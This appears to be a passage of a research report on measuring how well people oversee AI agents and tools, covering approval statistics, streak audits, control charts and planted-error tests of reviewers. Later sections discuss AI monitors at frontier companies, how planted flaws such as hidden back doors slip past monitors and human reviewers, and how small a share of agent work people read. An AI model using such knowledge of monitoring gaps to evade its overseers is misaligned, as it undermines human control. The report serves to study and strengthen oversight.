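The largest published set of usage data shows how hard the test is to apply. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent also rises, from 5% to around 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

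In Anthropic's interpretation, new users approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of Anthropic's other data suggest that more reliance was justified. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other firms use to build agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so users who interrupt after a mistake can often repair it.

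The other reading is that many experienced users have stopped checking. Interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic also says that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The rise in automatic approval could also have a cause other than over-trust, since the software required manual approval by default at the time and new users may not yet have changed the setting.

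Both figures are averages, and they may describe different people. Some experienced users may approve each action and interrupt often, while others approve everything automatically and leave the room. The averages would be the same if every experienced user approved actions automatically and watched closely. Interrupting also can't replace approval for the few irreversible actions, because by the time a user sees a deletion on the screen, it has already happened.

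The figures are good evidence that experienced users as a group haven't simply stopped paying attention. They don't show whether that attention is sufficient, because they include neither the error rate nor the share of errors that users stopped in time. To distinguish effective monitoring from over-trust, researchers would need to track harmful actions in comparable sessions with and without automatic approval. If experienced users monitor well, they should stop about as many of these actions before lasting damage with automatic approval as without it. If they stop far fewer, and the harm from the missed actions outweighs the time saved, they are over-trusting the agent.

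## Signs of over-trust in usage records

An office that looks for over-trust in its own log has the same problem as Anthropic, because the log records every approval and edit but usually not which outputs were wrong. Some patterns in the log are still good reasons to look more closely at how people review outputs.

### Two rates behind every approval

Williams describes reliance with two rates: how often a person accepts correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. The second is the catch rate, q. If a stands for the first and e for the tool's error rate, then

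approval rate = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − q).

A careful reviewer and one who reads nothing can have the same approval rate. Suppose two people each review 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. One rejects 18 of the wrong outputs and, by mistake, 10 correct ones. The other reads nothing and rejects 28 outputs at random, which catches fewer than one error on average. Both approve 97.2% of the outputs, close to the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts.

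Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right answers and often records the person's own answer before showing the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes that researchers can then count. Someone whose first answer was right may keep it despite wrong advice, or may over-rely on the AI by switching to the wrong answer. Someone whose first answer was wrong may accept or reject correct advice.

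Ordinary logs rarely contain the user's own first answer, since people use a drafting tool to avoid writing one. The logs show only how often the user accepted the tool's answer, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that agreement alone does not reveal how the advice influenced the user or whether the user was right. As a partial remedy, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This uses up some of the time the tool saves, so it is practical only for important decisions.

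### Sensitivity and criterion

An approval rate is ambiguous because it reflects two quantities that signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures separately. Sensitivity (d′) is how well an overseer tells flawed recommendations from sound ones. The criterion (c) is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before rejecting a recommendation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that oversee AI recommendations, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who check AI work in job tests.

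Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, which is the catch rate, and F the share of correct outputs that they reject. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The table shows how one reviewer might change in two different ways when 2% of outputs are wrong.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Correct outputs rejected | d′ | c | Approval rate |
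|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 93.5% |
| Needs more evidence before rejecting | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 97.5% |
| Tells right from wrong less well | 60% | 14.5% | 1.3 | 0.4 | 84.6% |

The catch rate falls to 60% in both cases, but the approval rate rises in one and drops in the other. Because 98% of the outputs are correct, the approval rate depends mostly on how often the reviewer approves correct ones.

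A reviewer can be right to raise the criterion for rejecting a tool's outputs when the tool makes fewer errors. In signal detection theory, the ideal reviewer rejects an output when the signs of trouble are sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one. The required ratio is (1 − e)/e, where e is the error rate, multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a missed error. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, (1 − e)/e rises from 9 to 99, so the reviewer should require evidence eleven times as strong before rejecting an output. Raising the criterion by that much is over-trust if the error rate has stayed at 10%.

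### Rising approval among 400 code reviewers

Public code repositories are a good place to look for such shifts because they keep every review. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back before it joins the main code. In *Habituation at the Gate* (June 2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied pull requests that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submitted over seven months of 2025. They took the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, and put each person's reviews in order.

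| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that only comment | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The median time between a pull request being opened and reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 in the second.

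Approval rates rose for agents' code but not for human-written code. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories, and 728 reviewers appeared in both sets. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' code and 37.8% of human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. It was lower still in July, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews. The comparison uses monthly totals and doesn't track individual reviewers, so a change in who was reviewing could explain part of the gap.

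### Three explanations, and the missing measurement

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that the agents deserved more approval. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews that then mostly ended in approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated and inspected less.

The paper favours habituation as the explanation, mainly because people whose approval rate rose more also tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). It argues that a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This isn't convincing, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer with good evidence that the code is better can sensibly inspect it less.

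The approval measure also produces part of this correlation. The approval rate is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer used to comment three times before approving and now comments once, the share of approvals doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the reviewer approves the pull request either way. Fewer rounds of comments could mean less careful reviews or better first drafts.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the agents improved. The pull requests stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not simply getting smaller ones. When Yu and colleagues predicted approval from a reviewer's experience and the date, experience mattered and the date hardly did. If the agents had generally improved, approval should have depended on the date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned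 to give the agents better instructions, and so received better code.

The study's main gap is that it did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents improved. The results show that behaviour changed, and the fall in comments makes it reasonable to suspect weaker inspection. To show over-trust, researchers would have to count the approved changes that contained errors and check whether that number grew.

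### Indicators that failed a second look

Reviewers who are losing interest might write vaguer or more repetitive comments, which software could monitor. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this idea in September on the same 400 reviewers. They scored 10,104 inline comments on four standard measures: variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something to be done. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, none of the measures declined significantly with experience, even among comments of similar length.

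A further test used sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A small classifier used these to guess whether five consecutive comments came from the first half ("early") or second half ("late") of a reviewer's comments. It scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines how many late groups it finds with how often its "late" label is right, compared with 0.71 for labelling every group late. The classifier recognised 88% of the late groups but also labelled about 62% of the early ones late, so an alarm based on it would go off most of the time.

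Even a better classifier would have shown only that a reviewer's comments changed over time, and they also change because the project moves on to other features. The follow-up also found that changes in approval predicted later changes in how specific the comments were, with little sign of the reverse. On this evidence, an office that monitors language as an early warning would get the warning after approvals had already shifted.

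*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that continuously estimated how much each user trusted it and how trustworthy it was, and flagged over-trust when the first estimate exceeded the second by a set margin. Fifteen people used it for 144 logged steps, while hidden observers introduced flaws into some of the answers. The software lowered its trustworthiness score before the user saw a flawed answer but updated the trust score only after the user had rated it, so it could flag over-trust before the user had a chance to react. Some flags may still have been right, since the trust score did not move after 16 of 25 introduced flaws. Such a detector has to compare what the user did with what the user could have known at that moment.

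### How long a run of approvals is suspicious

A simpler test needs only the approvals and an audited error rate, which an office can get by having someone check a random sample of outputs thoroughly. Suppose the audit finds errors in 2% of outputs, and a careful reviewer would catch 80% of them. Each output then has a 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% chance of leading that reviewer to reject an error. The chance of 200 approvals in a row is

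(1 − 0.016)^200 ≈ 4%.

A careful reviewer would therefore rarely produce such a run, which justifies a second look. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Audited error rate | Chance of 200 straight approvals by a careful reviewer | Run length that has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 45% | about 750 |
| 1% | 20% | about 370 |
| 2% | 4% | about 190 |
| 3% | 0.8% | about 120 |
| 5% | 0.03% | about 70 |

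The same 200 approvals are therefore unremarkable with a very good tool but alarming with a mediocre one. A small audit is too imprecise to distinguish the two cases. If it finds 4 errors in 200 outputs, the estimated error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%, nearly the whole range of the table. The audit also has to cover the kind of work the reviewer was approving, because a run of 200 routine test commands isn't evidence of how carefully someone reviews contracts.

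The 4% is slightly high, since even careful reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs. If this reviewer also rejects 1% of them, the chance of an unbroken run falls to about 0.5%. The 4% also applies only to a block of 200 reviews that the office chose in advance. Over 2,000 reviews, a careful reviewer with that 4% chance has about a three in four chance of at least one unbroken run of 200. An office that searches its whole log for long runs will therefore find them even if everyone is careful. If it tests one block from each of 50 such reviewers, it should expect about two of the blocks to be unbroken.

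A careful reviewer has a 4% chance of producing such a run of approvals, but the chance that a reviewer with the run is careful also depends on how many reviewers have stopped reading. Suppose one in ten has stopped and approves everything. Among 1,000 reviewers, those 100 will all produce the run, as will about 36 of the 900 careful ones, so a reviewer with the run has roughly a one in four chance of being careful. An accusation would therefore be premature, and the sensible next step is for a second person to check the approved outputs. If the error rate is 2% and nobody has been catching errors, 200 of those outputs should contain about 4 errors.

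Yu and colleagues also recommend "streak audits", which flag long runs for inspection. Even if an inspection confirms that a reviewer missed errors, the cause may not be trust. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving. Reducing these reviewers' workload would help them more than teaching them about the tool's limits.

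### Control charts for slower drift

A streak test finds people who have almost stopped rejecting errors, but it often misses people who have become half as careful. If the error rate is 2% and a person's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, the chance that they approve 200 outputs in a row is only 20%. Control charts, which factories have long used to watch for changes in production, are better suited to detecting this kind of decline.

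The basic chart plots a count for each period against its normal level. If a team reviews 2,000 outputs a month, 2% of them contain errors, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the team should correct about 32 errors a month, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the normal level, here at about 15 and 49, so that chance alone rarely takes the count outside them. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the team will correct about 16 a month, and the count will be 15 or below in nearly half of all months.

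This chart can't detect a decline in corrections in a small office. An office that reviews 500 outputs a month expects 8 corrections, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the lower limit would be below zero and even a month without corrections would not cross it.

A cumulative sum chart can detect a drop in corrections by adding up small shortfalls. Each month, the office adds 6 to a running total, subtracts the number of corrections, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With the usual 8 corrections a month, the total stays near zero. If corrections fall to 5, 3, 6, 4 and 2 over five months, the total goes to 1, 4, 4, 6 and 10. A rule to investigate when the total reaches 8 would detect a halved catch rate after a little over four months on average, and would give a false alarm less than once in ten years.

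Neither chart, nor a count of near misses, can show whether the reviewer has become less careful or the tool has improved. The office therefore has to repeat its audit when a chart crosses the limit, and mark every change of model or type of work on the chart. If the audited error rate has also halved, there may be nothing wrong.

### Which signals deserve the most weight

The table ranks five signals by how directly they bear on whether people are missing too many errors.

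| Rank | Signal | What would be a warning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Errors found later | More errors per 1,000 approved outputs | Harder work, a worse tool, a more thorough search |
| 2 | Corrections made | Fewer than the audited error rate predicts | A better tool since the audit, corrections outside the log |
| 3 | Streaks of approvals | A run too long for a careful reviewer | Easy work, an audit that is too small, chance |
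| 4 | Evidence opened | Approval without opening the source or the changed code | Checks by another route |
| 5 | Review time against difficulty | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Queues, interruptions, growing expertise |

Errors found later are the first sign to examine because they are the ones people missed. They can also help distinguish over-trust from justified trust. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate misses about the same number of errors however good the tool becomes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. A reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times as reliable as it is, but still does some checking, misses ten times as many. A drop in checking is therefore consistent with justified trust if the number of missed errors stays steady, but suggests over-trust if that number rises while the work and the tool stay the same.

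In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

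The lost comments may have mattered. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss defects that nobody has traced or that make the code harder to maintain. Automated reviewers had also taken over part of the work, and may have caught what people no longer did. The load on each reviewer had doubled, which could explain the silent approvals without any change in trust. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) makes a more informative comparison. It counts the fixes that follow merged agent pull requests and compares them with those that follow human-written ones, so a general rise in bug-fixing is not mistaken for a failure to review AI code.

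The number of corrections is available much sooner, and the audited error rate gives a figure to compare it with. But people don't always act on the errors they notice, or act where the log can record it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and only 10% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell right from wrong. But they changed their own ratings almost as often after a correct AI rating (17%) as after a wrong one (21%), understandably, since an expert who sees that the AI is wrong has no reason to change a rating that was already right. A log of changed ratings alone would have missed most of what these experts noticed. Streaks rank just below the number of corrections because they use the same information but reveal only an extreme decline.

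A log of the evidence a reviewer opened is most useful for showing what they did not open. A lawyer who approves a citation without opening the case, in the logged tool or anywhere else, can't have checked what the case says. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, but they have not tested this measure, and it could easily misclassify people who check in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom read the agent's plan or the test results instead of the code. This may be adequate for a prototype but reckless for a payment system. A record that someone opened the evidence is also little proof that they checked it well. One developer said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," about a feature they had shipped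 in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Review time comes last because logs seldom measure it and usually record only the time between two events. In Yu and colleagues' data, that interval more than tripled while the number of comments fell, so a manager who took it as a measure of effort would have thought that reviewers were becoming more careful. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) attributes such delays to queues, automated tests, release schedules and the availability of reviewers. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology start-up, adds that programmers often open a pull request before they have finished the work. Its researchers had to ask the two engineers whether they read every changed line. Time on screen would be a better measure, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described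 continuing to prompt and approve without thinking about the content.

How attention varies with risk may be a better sign of over-trust than the average time spent on review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects which merged some pull requests without review skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. People seem to have been deciding where review matters. If reviews of bug fixes became as rare as reviews of test changes, that would be a reason for concern even if the overall review rate had hardly changed.

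All of these signals become less reliable once people know their employer is watching them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value when it becomes a target. A reviewer can pass a streak test by rejecting a random output every hundred or so, and improve a time measure by leaving the window open over lunch. The catch rate itself, which an office can measure by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds, is much harder to fake.

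## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is an error that someone deliberately gives a reviewer, after making sure it can do no harm. The office knows which outputs contain planted errors, so it can measure the catch rate directly, which it can't do from a log of approvals. It can then use that rate to estimate how many real errors got through.

### How to run a test

A law firm that uses an AI tool to draft memos, for example, would begin by choosing errors of the kinds the tool really makes. Past near misses are a good source, but they over-represent errors that are easy to notice, so the firm should add some harder ones, such as a missing precedent or a real case cited for something it does not say. A competent reviewer must also be able to establish that each planted error is wrong. *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, altered 34 of the system's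 ratings but later discarded 8 of them, because either the experts had no clear consensus on the right rating or nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

The next step is to make the errors harmless. This is easy with an agent's commands. Anthropic changed only the text of the on-screen prompt, so approving a dangerous command did not run it. A memo is harder because it goes to other people after the review, along with any planted error the reviewer missed. The firm can plant errors in copies of old memos, or have its software hold each altered memo until someone restores the correct text.

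The software then inserts the errors at random, so that reviewers can't learn to expect one in every twentieth memo. Reviewers also must not be able to see the list of planted errors. But when American airports began testing baggage screeners this way, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that the aviation regulator had no controls over the use of the program's restricted passwords.

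For each planted error, the firm records whether the reviewer caught it. It also records how often reviewers object to correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The firm should decide beforehand whether an error counts as caught when the reviewer questions it or only when the reviewer corrects it.

Finally, the firm tells the reviewer which error was planted, preferably at once. Otherwise someone may spend time investigating a mistake the tool never made. Reviewers who missed the error also see what they overlooked.

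### Radar, software and airport baggage

The operators of SAGE, an American air-defence system, were among the first people to work with planted events, which helped keep them alert at their radar screens. In 1970 Gerald Weinberg proposed planting errors for programmers in a book on the psychology of programming. Software would insert random errors into a program and keep a hidden record of them. The rate at which the programmer found these errors would indicate how quickly they were finding the unknown errors already in the program. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate people. Two years later Harlan Mills of IBM used planted faults to estimate how many real faults remained in a program.

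Airports routinely use a version of this method called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported on its introduction at American checkpoints, where officials hoped that random fictional threats would make screeners more diligent. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which now runs those checkpoints, says in *Threat Image Projection* that it uses the results to evaluate individual officers and shape their training.

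The results can have consequences for screeners. American screeners who fall below a secret monthly target may need remedial training, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US government's audit office. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who miss a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work.

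Even a long-running programme can fail to make full use of its data. GAO found that airports did not send complete results to the national database in any of the years it examined, partly because of incompatible software. This limited what TSA could learn about training from the results.

### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic reported the largest published test of people reviewing an AI agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

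With so many testers, chance alone could move that figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether it applies to developers at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Developers with their own files at stake might catch more. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful, and the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous. Even more people would probably miss an over-broad cloud role, such as the one Anthropic's own classifier blocked.

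Testers rejected the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the study compared different people rather than tracking each person's attention over time. Only testers with long sessions could see the command after 50 prompts, and they may have differed from the rest, for instance by approving prompts faster from the start. Planting several commands at random points in each person's session would separate these explanations, although the first command might put the person on guard.

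Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was arguing for its automatic classifier, which it was about to make the default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This interest doesn't make the catch rate wrong, but it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in the result to repeat the test.

The planted commands also help interpret Anthropic's usage figures, in which people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. If people reject about 3% of ordinary prompts and 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, their sensitivity (d′) is about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. The careful reviewer in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4. These estimates are rough because the two percentages come from different people, but they suggest that reviewers recognised danger poorly and needed strong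 evidence before rejecting a prompt.

Many commands never reach a reviewer. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A catch rate measured at the prompt therefore overstates the protection human review gives across all use.

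### Experts with a misleading assistant

Experts did better in *EduPanel*, published in July 2026, though they still missed more than half of the planted errors. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first worked alone and then saw the AI's ratings and reasons. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of those ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors had been planted.

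The experts' catch rate was 44%, with 10% false alarms, based on 26 usable planted errors. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two-point errors to 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors. Four points is the widest gap the scale allows, so the experts missed nearly half of even the most extreme errors.

The experts and Anthropic's testers did different tasks, so the contrast with Anthropic's 13.6% should not be read as one between experts and programmers. The experts had already formed their own view of each video and had to say how far they agreed with every AI rating. Errors were also common, because the researchers had altered 34 of the 120 ratings. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary prompts. A catch rate depends on the task and the way of working, so an office can't use a published study's rate as its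 own.

The experts seldom changed their own ratings, and when they did after seeing a planted error, only 17% of the changes went towards the false rating. So a missed error did not always do damage, because the expert's original rating still stood. People who use AI to write a first draft lack that protection, and any error they miss goes into the final version.

### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

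A count of near misses is ambiguous because it depends on the catch rate, and planted errors supply that missing figure. If reviewers catch s of S planted errors and r real ones, and real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is

r × S/s.

Say an office plants 50 errors in a month's work. Its reviewers catch 10 of them (20%) and 4 real errors. The best estimate is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 real errors in total, so the reviewers probably missed 16.

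The estimate is imprecise because 50 tests is a small sample. At 95% confidence, a result of 10 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 11% to 33%. Dividing the 4 real errors that reviewers caught by those two rates gives a total of roughly 12 to 36 real errors, of which reviewers missed 8 to 32. The table shows how the range depends on the test.

| Planted errors caught | Catch rate | Real errors caught | Estimated real errors | Range from the catch rate alone |
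|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 4 | 20 | 12 to 36 |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 4 | 20 | 15 to 27 |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 4 | 5 | 5 to 6 |

These ranges are still too narrow, because the number of real errors caught also varies by chance. With 20 real errors and a catch rate of 20%, reviewers could easily have caught 2 or 6 instead of 4. Allowing for both kinds of chance widens the first row's range to something like 7 to 55. Planting more errors would do little to reduce this added uncertainty, but counting the real errors caught over several months would help if the tool and the work stay the same.

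Even so, the estimate can be good enough to act on. The test makes it very unlikely that the tool made about 4 errors a month and the reviewers caught them all, which an office might have believed after logging 4 near misses and no harm.

### When planted errors differ from real ones

The formula is accurate only if reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate. The office will underestimate how many real errors it has missed if the planted ones are easier to catch, and overestimate if they are harder.

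A software competition shows how far off the formula's estimate can be. In 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched real open-source programs for security flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about. The formula then gives 18 × 63/54 = 21 real flaws, which would leave only 3 undiscovered, and that is hard to believe of real software. The planted flaws were probably ones that a good system could be expected to find, whereas some real flaws are far more obscure.

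Airport tests have the same weakness. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to judge 600 of the combined images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat looked badly placed or because no attacker would have hidden it there. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had added one to a bag. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the planted threats, and the researchers conclude that this probably overestimates how many real threats they would detect.

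*EduPanel* made its test fairer by dropping planted errors that required outside knowledge, but this also made the test easier than real work. One of the videos put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts at first accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Reviewers of AI output face errors like that too, so the 44% detection rate is probably too high for errors in general.

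An office can check how well its planted errors stand in for real ones. Ghanem proposes a ratio for finding out whether AI systems that check one another's work share blind spots, and it also suits human reviewers:

ρ = (miss rate on the tool's own errors)/(miss rate on planted errors).

A ρ of 1 means the planted errors are a fair substitute for real ones, and a higher value means the real ones are harder to catch. To measure the miss rate for real errors, someone has to check a random sample of reviewed work thoroughly enough to find nearly all its errors. If reviewers miss 20% of planted errors but 40% of real ones, ρ is 2. If they caught 60 real errors, an estimate based on the planted errors would be 75 real errors in total, with 15 missed. The actual total would be 100, with 40 missed. Thorough checks are expensive, so an office might do one or two a year and use planted errors to track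 the catch rate in between.

Comparisons between catch rates are more reliable than the rates themselves. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do better on planted images also do better in a certification test. An office can therefore learn from a fall in its catch rate from 60% to 40%, even if neither figure matches the rate for real errors, as long as the planted errors stay equally difficult.

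Planting errors can also test changes to the way people review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people use a new display of an AI agent's work to decide whether its answers were right. They found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was correct. The result is tentative because the sample was so small. But a manager who looked only at speed and confidence, without knowing which answers were wrong, would have thought the new display was a clear improvement.

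### Deception, and the effect of knowing

Reviewers may feel deceived when they learn that a manager has put false material in their work. An office can avoid most of this resentment by announcing the tests in advance and keeping only their timing and content secret. Airport screeners know that some threats are fictional, and the method still works. Announcing the tests also gives staff a chance to object to errors that are unfair or could reach a client.

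Much of the resentment will depend on what the office does with the results. Few offices can plant enough errors to judge individuals. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has about a 19% chance of catching no more than one of five planted errors, so disciplining everyone with such a score would punish some reviewers for bad luck. Results for a whole team are more reliable and are enough to estimate the number of missed errors.

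Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that tests with planted errors plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers act differently when they suspect a test. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like. TSA's *Covert Testing* describes officers who adapt until they consistently discover the testers' methods, and the testers then have to devise harder ones. If an office reuses its planted errors, its catch rate will rise even if people review real work no better than before.

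Some of the change in behaviour is useful, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, and planting errors makes them more common. In the office with 20 real errors, 50 planted ones among 1,000 outputs would raise the share of outputs with an error from 2% to 7%. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched displays of letters for a T or an O, each present in one display in ten. In one experiment, adding 50 displays with a planted target raised the share of real targets they found from 69% to 74%.

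The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. Detection of the letter that the researchers planted most often rose from 71% to 79%. Detection of the other letter rose from 67% to 70%, which could have been due to chance. In another experiment, there was no benefit for a letter that they never planted. Eye tracking suggested that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had met most often in the tests. A law firm that plants only invented citations may therefore train its reviewers to find invented citations without making them better at noticing a missing precedent.

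The effect of the feedback is less clear. Students who received it found 75% of the targets and those who did not found 68%, but the gap was not significantly different in the part of the experiment without planted targets, so the two groups may have differed anyway. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss, because a planted target that someone overlooks can't change how common they think targets are unless they are told about it.

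Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing a contract, but some evidence comes from real work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. If planting errors does make reviewers more careful, an office has a reason to continue after it has measured the catch rate, and it should expect the rate to fall if it stops.

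### A proposal for frontier AI companies

The leading AI companies use agents for much of their own research. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed planted errors as a way for governments to see how well companies check those agents. Each company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout its agents' work. It would then report the share that both its AI monitors and its human reviewers missed, either directly to the government or in the safety reports that some laws already require. For major decisions, companies would also report how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from agents.

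The proposal has precedents outside airports. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they do not, alongside patient samples. Outside testers have already used planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

Testing the whole process matters because people see so little of the agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from companies' reports that people review less than 0.01% of it. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after further automatic filtering. A test that covered only those 50 could produce an excellent catch rate even though people read almost nothing else.

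Pistillo and colleagues' definition of "escape" needs more work. They count flaws that neither the monitors nor the people identify, so it is unclear whether a flaw has escaped if a monitor flags it but nobody acts on it. For example, a company plants 100 flaws and its monitors flag 90. Automatic filters pass 30 of those to a person, who recognises 15. The escape rate is 10% if a flag is enough to count a flaw as caught, but 85% if a person has to recognise it. Companies should therefore report the result for each stage. They should also report how many flaws they planted, what kinds they were and who chose them, because a company could otherwise lower its escape rate by planting easier ones.

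## What the log should record

An office that plants errors needs a log that marks them and shows what each reviewer did with them. The office needs more information to estimate an error rate, grade a near miss or investigate a long run of approvals, and most of that information cannot be recovered later. The table lists thirteen fields that cover these uses.

| Field | Question it answers | What stays unknown without it | Source |
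|---|---|---|---|
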